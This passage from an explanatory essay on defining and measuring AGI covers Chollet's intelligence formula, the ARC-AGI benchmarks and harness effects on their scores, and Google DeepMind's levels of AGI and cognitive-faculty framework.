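| Preloaded expert | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner had to hear the same lessons several times. The expert may have needed only a few hands of practice, so an evaluator who counted trials would call it the fastest learner of the three. But the formula ranks the expert last because its programmers had done nearly all the work.

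Chollet's definition doesn't depend on any benchmark, but it does depend on performance, since skill is one of the factors and a system that never succeeds at anything scores zero. It still separates intelligence from performance more sharply than most definitions do, because the three card players perform identically but their scores differ by up to a factor of twelve.

Nobody can calculate the score of a real system. No general method finds the shortest program for a task, the same obstacle Legg and Hutter faced, and nobody knows how to measure how much of a solution a large neural network already contains. To get around these problems, Chollet designed a test that tries to keep priors and experience small for everyone who takes it.

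### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "recolour the largest shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Giving only a few examples limits the solver's experience. To limit priors, the puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects and geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

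Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks and an annual competition. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

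Version 2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, so a typical one takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2.

The foundation believes that some of this progress came from training on ARC-style puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few possible puzzles are new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving puzzles given as grids of numbers, referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned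 neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that data raised its score.

The scoring can't settle the matter, because it counts correct answers and leaves out the denominator of Chollet's formula. Some researchers have tried to account for the denominator by restricting what their systems know. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles, and argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data. By Chollet's definition, that 44% might reflect more intelligence than a large model's 98.5%, although the leaderboard ranks the large model higher.

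### Games with no instructions

Version 3, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most a handful of keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and then work out that the goal is to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

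The first level of each game is a gentle introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". They also tested the games for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

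The score for a level depends on how many actions an agent uses compared with people:

Level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it would get 1%, but the examiners stop it at five times the human median. An agent that beats the baseline can earn a little over 100% on a level, to make up for a weaker level. The paper's text caps the level score at 115%, but its formula caps it at about 132%.

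Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes the game but takes twice as many actions as people on every level scores only 25%. Whether the second agent is less intelligent is debatable, but the foundation wanted to penalise players that win by trying everything.

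The foundation set the baseline by testing members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the paper reports 486. Participants received roughly $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people finished. It first set h for each level to the number of actions taken by the second-best player. Because one lucky early choice could set that standard, the foundation switched to the median among players who completed the level.

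The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game. In the published data for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. An AI that scores 100% performs well above the typical tester.

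Counting actions also captures only part of Chollet's definition. It measures how much experience a player needs inside the game, but a model that had trained on a million similar games might need few actions because of that training. The foundation guards against this by keeping the test games secret and unlike the public ones, but it doesn't measure a model's priors. The action count also leaves out computing costs. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

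### From under 1% to 100%

At the March launch, the best leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play to find out why newer models were still scoring below 0.5%. The models often noticed what a key did without working out how that mattered to the game. They also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves testing the wrong idea. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The game actually involved pushing and matching shapes, and on the second level the model kept its false theory and made no progress. Like Clever Hans, it had succeeded for the wrong reason, which only the record of its moves and reasoning revealed.

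Scores rose quickly from July. These are results on the semi-private games, from ARC Prize's own pages and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Listed in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
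| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't state which harness produced each score in its list of results. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, which must be the adapter's figure, since Faisal reports 81.2% under the standard harness. It also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%.

Some other recent models still score very low on version 3. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on it, compared with 94.5% on version 1 and 78.1% on version 2. A model that can infer a rule from finished examples evidently can't always find the evidence for itself.

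ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra kept track of games in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even once it could finish the games. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, since a leading model that has worked out a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

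The annual competition differs in requiring entrants to run their systems offline on limited hardware, and to publish their code if they want prize money. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The track's $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100% according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, went unclaimed.

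*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entrant's system in detail. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for the games, using an open-source language model that the project had compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions. It writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts into files, which it can consult once the earlier conversation no longer fits in its context. No weights change in response to the test games. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together rather than to any single component, which makes it hard to say which part of the system is intelligent.

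### Two scores for the same weights

The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and in it Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises conversations that grow too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

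OpenAI had complained about the difference in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%, but the two models played different games, and the public ones are easier.

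A similar mix-up followed in September. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including one in the same outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6's 7.8% with the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Constantin also notes that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% with the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort without it. If "none" really means no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting must come from how the adapter handles the game's history.

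Constantin's headline goes too far, though. OpenAI's similar settings raised GPT-5.6's score to only 38.3%, and that was on easier games. The harness made a large difference to both models' scores, but Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 with either harness.

The two scores measure systems that use the same model with different memories, so neither score measures the model alone. The model's weights stay fixed throughout a game, and the standard harness, too, supplies a memory, in the form of notes.

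Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind favour judging the whole system. They argue that outsiders often can't separate a model from its tools and other components, and that results for the model alone would be a poor guide to how it performs in use. They add that the human brain has modules too. They admit that, awkwardly, a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools as the AI.

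By that standard, the adapter is arguably the fairer of the two conditions. The human testers had no notepad and could not run code, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A player who forgot their thoughts after every move and had to rely on written notes would be at a serious disadvantage. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the minimal interface, and a common interface makes models from different companies easier to compare. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

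The choice of harness affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7% with the adapter but loses by 70.3% to 81.2% under the standard harness, so anyone who claims that one is the better learner has to specify the harness.

A whole system can also score well without learning anything. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. Chollet's formula would give it a low score, because a system that contains the solution from the start has priors close to 1 and almost no generalisation difficulty left.

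Most harnesses fall between a general aid, such as a memory, and a set of answers to particular games. For the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The paper concludes that success on games the builders had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The example doesn't fit that conclusion very well, since neither game was among the original three. It suggests the harness helped on some new games but not others.

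Chollet has since drawn a more useful distinction, The Decoder reports. He rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings that are available to every customer. This permits the Provider Adapter. In the terms of his definition, a harness is ruled out if it adds priors about the task, as a list of strategies for ARC games does. Preserving a model's own thoughts adds none.

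The line is still hard to apply in practice. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran two self-improving agents with the same model and no inside information about the games. One learned more at about a seventh of the price, scoring 20.54% on the public set for $774 while the other scored 8.25% for $5,674. Systems with equal scores can also differ in efficiency. According to Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, a harness called PRO-LONG matches the ARC-AGI-3 scores of two specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, with roughly a fifth of the billed text. PRO-LONG keeps the history of a game in an outside log and looks up only the parts it needs. If intelligence is efficiency, some of it can evidently lie in how a system organises its memory.

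### Saturation and the moving goal

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, while life outside the games is messier and more open-ended.

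The definition covers every skill that people can learn, so a single family of games that people can learn and an AI can't is enough to show that the AI doesn't meet it. Success at one family doesn't show that the AI can learn the other skills, so ARC-AGI can provide strong evidence against AGI but only limited evidence for it.

The foundation was less careful when the evidence supported its position. In April it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," referring to its records of people playing the games. By September the gap between AI and the people in those records had closed, and the foundation no longer denied that AGI had arrived but declined to claim that it had. The next test was already in preparation. The foundation calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target", and TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports plans for annual releases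 up to version 5. If the designers choose each new test because current AI fails it, AI will fail every new ARC test when it is released.

This is a fair objection to treating any one launch score as news about AGI. In July, when GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* suggested that the low scores might matter little once models had better memories. That is roughly what happened for the leading models within two months. The objection is weaker against the series as a whole, because the definition of AGI stayed the same while the tests changed. A search for things that people learn easily and machines don't is informative as long as it can fail, and we would learn something if the designers found each replacement test harder to think of than the one before.

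ARC-AGI-4 will put more strain on the definition. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. So far the standard has been what untrained members of the public can do in a test centre in San Francisco. If they can also do the new tasks, the standard will not change. If the tasks require a kind of invention that most people never manage, the foundation would have raised the standard from ordinary to exceptional human ability, and an AI could fail the tasks even if it learned any ordinary skill as efficiently as people do.

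## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its cognitive framework

In *Position*, better known as the "Levels of AGI" paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed what has become the best-known taxonomy of AI systems that includes performance as a criterion. It has separate levels for matching ordinary people and matching exceptional ones, since AGI could mean either. The researchers did not propose a test for the taxonomy, but Google DeepMind published a plan for building one in 2026.

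### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. *Capabilities, not processes.* What a system can do matters. How it does it, and whether it is conscious, don't.
2. *Generality and performance.* AGI needs both.
3. *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones.* A system doesn't need a robot body, but it does need to be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.
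4. *Potential, not deployment.* A system that could do a job counts even if the law stops anyone from using it.
5. *Ecological validity.* Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
6. *A path, not a single endpoint.* AGI should have levels, as driving automation does.

Morris and colleagues adopt the first principle partly because they think it is much easier to measure what a machine can do than to find out whether it thinks. In a footnote, they allow that interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, may one day produce measures of process relevant to defining AGI.

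The resulting grid has a column for narrow systems, a column for general ones, and six levels of performance.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 (in 2023) |
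| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for writing English includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Competent at writing short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, so the models counted as Emerging AGI.

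Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the level closest to what most earlier definitions meant, while OpenAI's definition fits Exceptional AGI better. The distinction helps in interpreting company announcements. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Google DeepMind considers AGI close, but on the company's own scale "AGI" could mean anything from a machine as good as the median professional to one that beats 99% of them.

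### Placing a chess program and an agent

Stockfish, a free chess program, is easy to place. It only plays chess, so it belongs in the narrow column. The comparison group is adults who can play chess, and Stockfish beats all of them, including the world champion, so it is at level 5. The data are excellent because huge numbers of games by people and programs have been recorded.

Stockfish is so strong that the exact comparison group doesn't matter, but it would matter for a weaker program. One that beats 60% of tournament players might beat 95% of everyone who knows the rules. It would then be Competent if "skilled" means tournament players, and Expert if it means anyone who knows the rules. Morris and colleagues have the same problem with DALL-E 2, an early image generator. They call it Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but under their own rule they should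 compare it with people who have learned to draw.

Now take a late-2026 agent built on a large language model. It handles a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn at least some new ones, so it probably belongs in the general column. To find its row, an evaluator would need

- a list of the cognitive tasks that count;
- for each task, the results of a sample of skilled adults who did it under comparable conditions;
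- the agent's own results on each task;
- the share of tasks on which it has to meet a level's standard.

Nobody has a complete list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of them an agent must do well. Human results exist for chess and some exams, but nobody knows how well a skilled adult at the 90th percentile chairs a difficult meeting or comforts a friend. AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, so the agent may well be superhuman at a few tasks, but this doesn't show how well it does most of them. Its row is therefore an informed guess. The 2023 placements were also informed guesses. Morris and colleagues call them approximate and say that unambiguous placements will require a standard benchmark.

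Percentiles also make a system's level depend on what people can do. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that this may vary by task. They would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. But if skilled translators work with an AI translator and correct its mistakes, most of them may do better than the AI alone. The AI could then drop from Expert to below Competent without getting worse.

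### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, by the role AI plays in a person's work. At level 0 the person does everything. From level 1 to level 5, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work while the person gives feedback, and finally an agent that acts alone.

"Levels of AGI" describes greater capability as "unlocking" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. Using AI as a consultant, for instance, is likely to work well with either an Expert narrow AI or an Emerging AGI. The paper predicts that full autonomy will work well only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, since it requires an AI that acts as people want without constant oversight and consults them when it should. A company can still give an agent more autonomy than its abilities justify.

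The two scales can also rank a self-driving car differently. Morris and colleagues say that a car at SAE's level 5, which can drive itself anywhere, would probably be Exceptional or Superhuman as a narrow AI. A car that drove itself everywhere but crashed often would rank much lower on performance but keep its SAE level.

### Degrees of generality

A grid with two columns treats generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose six levels:

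| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | – |
| G.1 | Master one task, without transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo |
| G.3 | Operate successfully in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Operate successfully in most domains of human cognition | – |
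| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | – |

The objection is a fair criticism of the grid, but less so of the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold," and a range can be wider or narrower.

On the finer scale, G.3 still covers a very wide range, from agents that work in three domains to those that work in just under half of all domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could control a browser and ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't, but they share a level. It is also sometimes unclear what to rate. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi with a separate network for each game, so the learning method looks like G.2 while each trained network is only G.1.

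### One system with two breadths

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say how well an agent must do to "master" a task or operate "successfully", but a system's breadth depends on that standard. Suppose there are only ten cognitive tasks, and an evaluator has somehow found the percentile that Assistant A reaches among skilled adults on each. Assistant B is included for comparison.

| Task | Assistant A | Assistant B |
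|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | 96 | 99 |
| Summarise a report | 93 | 95 |
| Write a short program | 91 | 99 |
| Solve maths problems | 90 | 98 |
| Draft a contract | 78 | 94 |
| Plan a trip | 71 | 91 |
| Tutor a pupil | 64 | 40 |
| Negotiate a price | 55 | 35 |
| Learn a new board game | 42 | 15 |
| Manage a month-long project | 20 | 10 |
| **Tasks at or above the 50th percentile** | **8** | **6** |
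| **Tasks at or above the 90th percentile** | **4** | **6** |

Assistant A covers eight tasks if the threshold is the 50th percentile and four if it is the 90th. Assistant B covers six at either threshold. A is therefore more general than B at the 50th percentile but less general at the 90th.

Their levels on DeepMind's grid also depend on the share of tasks required. If "most" means more than half, A is Competent AGI and B is Expert AGI. If it means at least 80%, A is still Competent, but B falls to Emerging (assuming it does better than an unskilled person at everything). Morris and colleagues use "most" when they introduce the grid, but later say they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning a new skill is compulsory and is tested with a board game, neither assistant is Competent.

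An evaluator can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting results for every threshold. Let b(t) be the share of tasks on which a system reaches at least the t-th percentile. For system A, b(50) = 0.8 and b(90) = 0.4. One system is unambiguously broader than another only if its b(t) is never lower and is sometimes higher. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because A covers more tasks at every threshold from the 11th percentile to the 64th, and B covers more from the 72nd upwards.

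Defining breadth by the tasks a system can carry out requires some performance threshold, because carrying out a task means making some progress on it. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig came close to the simpler approach of defining breadth without a threshold in 2023, when they argued that the leading language models were already AGI. They considered generality the key property, and the models could discuss many topics and carry out many tasks in several languages. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet general enough at a useful level. This looks like a dispute about where to put the threshold, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also need a minimum standard, though a much lower one.

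One could also define generality as evenness, so that a system is general if it does about equally well at everything. This criterion ignores the overall level of performance, so it would count a program that fails every task as perfectly general. It therefore needs a minimum standard too.

An engineer can determine the breadth of a system's *input* without measuring its performance. For example, a chess engine accepts only chess positions, while a language model accepts any text. But GPT-2 also accepts any text, so this criterion can't distinguish it from the late-2026 agent.

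### Ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Shane Legg, addressed the question of which tasks to test. They drew on psychology and neuroscience to divide cognition into ten faculties. The last two in the table combine the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
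| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information, and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses and switching strategy |
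| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions in particular domains |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

The list classifies abilities rather than AI systems, much as the decathlon's ten events name kinds of athletic ability without ranking any athlete. The descriptions mention success ("valid", "effective", "appropriately") because an ability is an ability to do something, but they don't set a level of success.

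The list follows Marr's distinction by leaving out how a system does things, with a few exceptions. Burnell and colleagues say that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count as reasoning. But two systems could reach the same valid conclusions, one by pattern matching and the other by logical steps, so ruling out the first is a judgement about process. The list also includes the generation of internal thoughts, though Burnell and colleagues admit that these may be impossible to evaluate. They are more consistent about memory, where they don't adopt the division between short-term and long-term memory because it describes mechanisms of the human brain that an AI may not have.

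Some AI abilities are hard to place on the list because people don't have them. A language model, for example, receives text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues count this as a form of perception and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They expect future versions of the list to include more abilities that humans lack.

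People can use the framework's list of ten faculties without its scoring. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that engineers can add to a language-model agent, and sorts the faculties by what the controller contributes to each. The paper claims measured effects on only two and behavioural evidence for a third. It treats perception, attention and memory as matters of architecture, attributes generation, reasoning and problem solving to the underlying model, and puts learning out of scope. Engineers can use this classification to see which of an agent's abilities the controller might affect, but it doesn't measure how intelligent the agent is.

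### From faculties to a profile

Burnell and colleagues use measurement to assess a whole system. In their three-stage protocol, they test the AI on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people, and then plot where the AI falls in the human distribution.

Each task should isolate one faculty, so that a low score points to a specific weakness. Developers shouldn't be able to see the tasks in advance, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and in difficulty for people, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI.

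Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels compare it with "skilled adults". The 90th percentile is therefore a different standard in each scheme. Most people in a representative sample can't program, so an AI could beat 90% of them at programming and still be worse than the median programmer.

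The result is a profile with ten positions, one for each faculty, rather than a single AGI score like the one Dan Hendrycks's group has proposed. To get each position, an evaluator can add up the task scores or use a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Burnell and colleagues also ask evaluators to report how uncertain each position is, because the tasks may be poor or may not isolate the intended faculty, and an AI may give different answers when it repeats a task.

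Google DeepMind's cognitive framework describes a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together, because the half that the system beats at memory may not be the half that it beats at reasoning. If people's scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% of people are below the median on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty would therefore beat only about 9% of people on all ten. By the same calculation, only about 9% of people are above the median on all ten, so this is a much harder standard to meet than being an average person.

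The profile supports a stronger conclusion at the top end. If a system is at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties, at most 1% of people beat it on any given faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one. The system therefore matches or beats at least 90% of the sample on all ten, however the faculties are correlated.

Burnell and colleagues say a system that lags behind people in even one faculty would clearly not match the generality of human intelligence. This is stricter than the 2023 grid, which requires a system to meet a standard on only most tasks. Burnell and colleagues don't yet know how much a weakness in each faculty would matter in practice. A system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects, but they call for experiments to test such links. They also want separate measurements of a system's speed and its tendencies, such as willingness to take risks,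 because a profile of abilities includes neither.

### Benchmarks from a hackathon

Existing benchmarks left large gaps in the list, so Google DeepMind asked the public to help fill them. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes through Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant explains the premise that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

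One winner in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two makers, describes a game in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Partway through, the goal changes, and a good player changes strategy. A Claude Haiku model spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but kept building because it had to finish what it had started. A person who did this would seem to lack cognitive flexibility, one of the executive functions.

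Turn Bench ran 100 scenarios in each of eight variants, but only five people tested the games. They found the battle games, the harder of its two sets, trivial. Five people are too few to provide the distribution of human performance that a cognitive profile needs. The designer doubts that success in the games predicts success at real work, and suspects that scores depend partly on how well a prompt brings out a model's abilities.

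*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, tested seven models on 100 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and Gemma-3-27B lowest, at 0.30. Newer models have since overtaken these seven. To place the seven models on a cognitive profile, an evaluator would also need scores from a representative sample of people on the same items.

The judging drew complaints. nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that online critics accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. Even if the critics were right, a benchmark written by an AI could still be valid. A more serious problem for the framework is that it calls for private tests, while open-source results are part of the point of a hackathon, according to a summary of a talk by Kaggle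 staff from AI Engineer (2026). Anyone can play the Turn Bench games online, including people who are training models.

Google DeepMind's next public benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Kelly (2026) announced the set of 544 prompts on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. An evaluator measuring breadth must therefore also decide how reliably a model must answer a question before it counts as able to do so.

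### Levels as gates on test batteries

Morris and colleagues defined their levels first and left the benchmark for later. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, makes test scores the definition. Chojecki sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, planning and tool use, with several batteries of tasks in each. A system's score for a family is its *lowest* score on any battery in it:

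F_f(π) = the minimum of F(π, B) over all batteries B in family f

Here π is the system, F(π, B) is its score on battery B, and θ_{f,ℓ} is the pass mark, or gate, for family f at level ℓ. The system is at level ℓ if F_f(π) ≥ θ_{f,ℓ} for every family f and it keeps passing when testers vary the tasks within set limits.

Suppose a system scores 0.95, 0.93 and 0.61 on three reasoning batteries and the gate is 0.8. Its average is 0.83, but it fails because its lowest score, 0.61, is below the gate. Under this rule, a developer can't hide a weakness behind strong results elsewhere, and adding a battery can lower a system's level but never raise it.

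The scale runs from AAI-0 to AAI-4, where AAI stands for "autonomous AI", but the descriptions of the levels don't follow from the gates. AAI-0 systems are narrow and need human oversight at every step, and AAI-2 systems are capable assistants with short memories. If a company requires a highly capable agent to ask permission before every step, the agent's scores may qualify it for a high level even though it needs the oversight described for AAI-0. AAI-4, which Chojecki labels AGI, requires a system to keep improving across many batteries by its own efforts. A system with perfect scores couldn't qualify, because its scores couldn't improve.

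A deeper difference from the 2023 grid is that Chojecki's scheme defines being at a level as passing its gates, so replacing a bad battery of tests changes the level itself. This is close to Bridgman's doctrine that a concept is nothing more than the operations that measure it. Morris and colleagues instead define their levels by how systems compare with skilled adults, so if a benchmark for Competent AGI contained bad questions, they could say that it had misclassified some systems.

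Chojecki tries to depend less on particular tests by treating all possible batteries as points in a space, with similar ones close together. If a system's score never changes by more than L times the distance between two batteries, a tester can run a well-spread sample and put limits on the system's scores on the rest. With L = 2, the score on a battery at a distance of 0.05 from a tested one can differ by at most 0.1. But Chojecki also motivates the project by noting that a system may excel on one dataset and fail catastrophically on nearby tasks. Unless the mathematical distance places such tasks much farther apart than ordinary similarity would, L will be too large for the limits to be useful.

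## Scoring AI by the abilities psychologists measure in people

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework places an AI system separately on each of ten abilities and gives no overall score. Five months earlier, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had published *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar list of abilities to give each system a single score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the theory behind most modern IQ tests.

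### A map of human abilities

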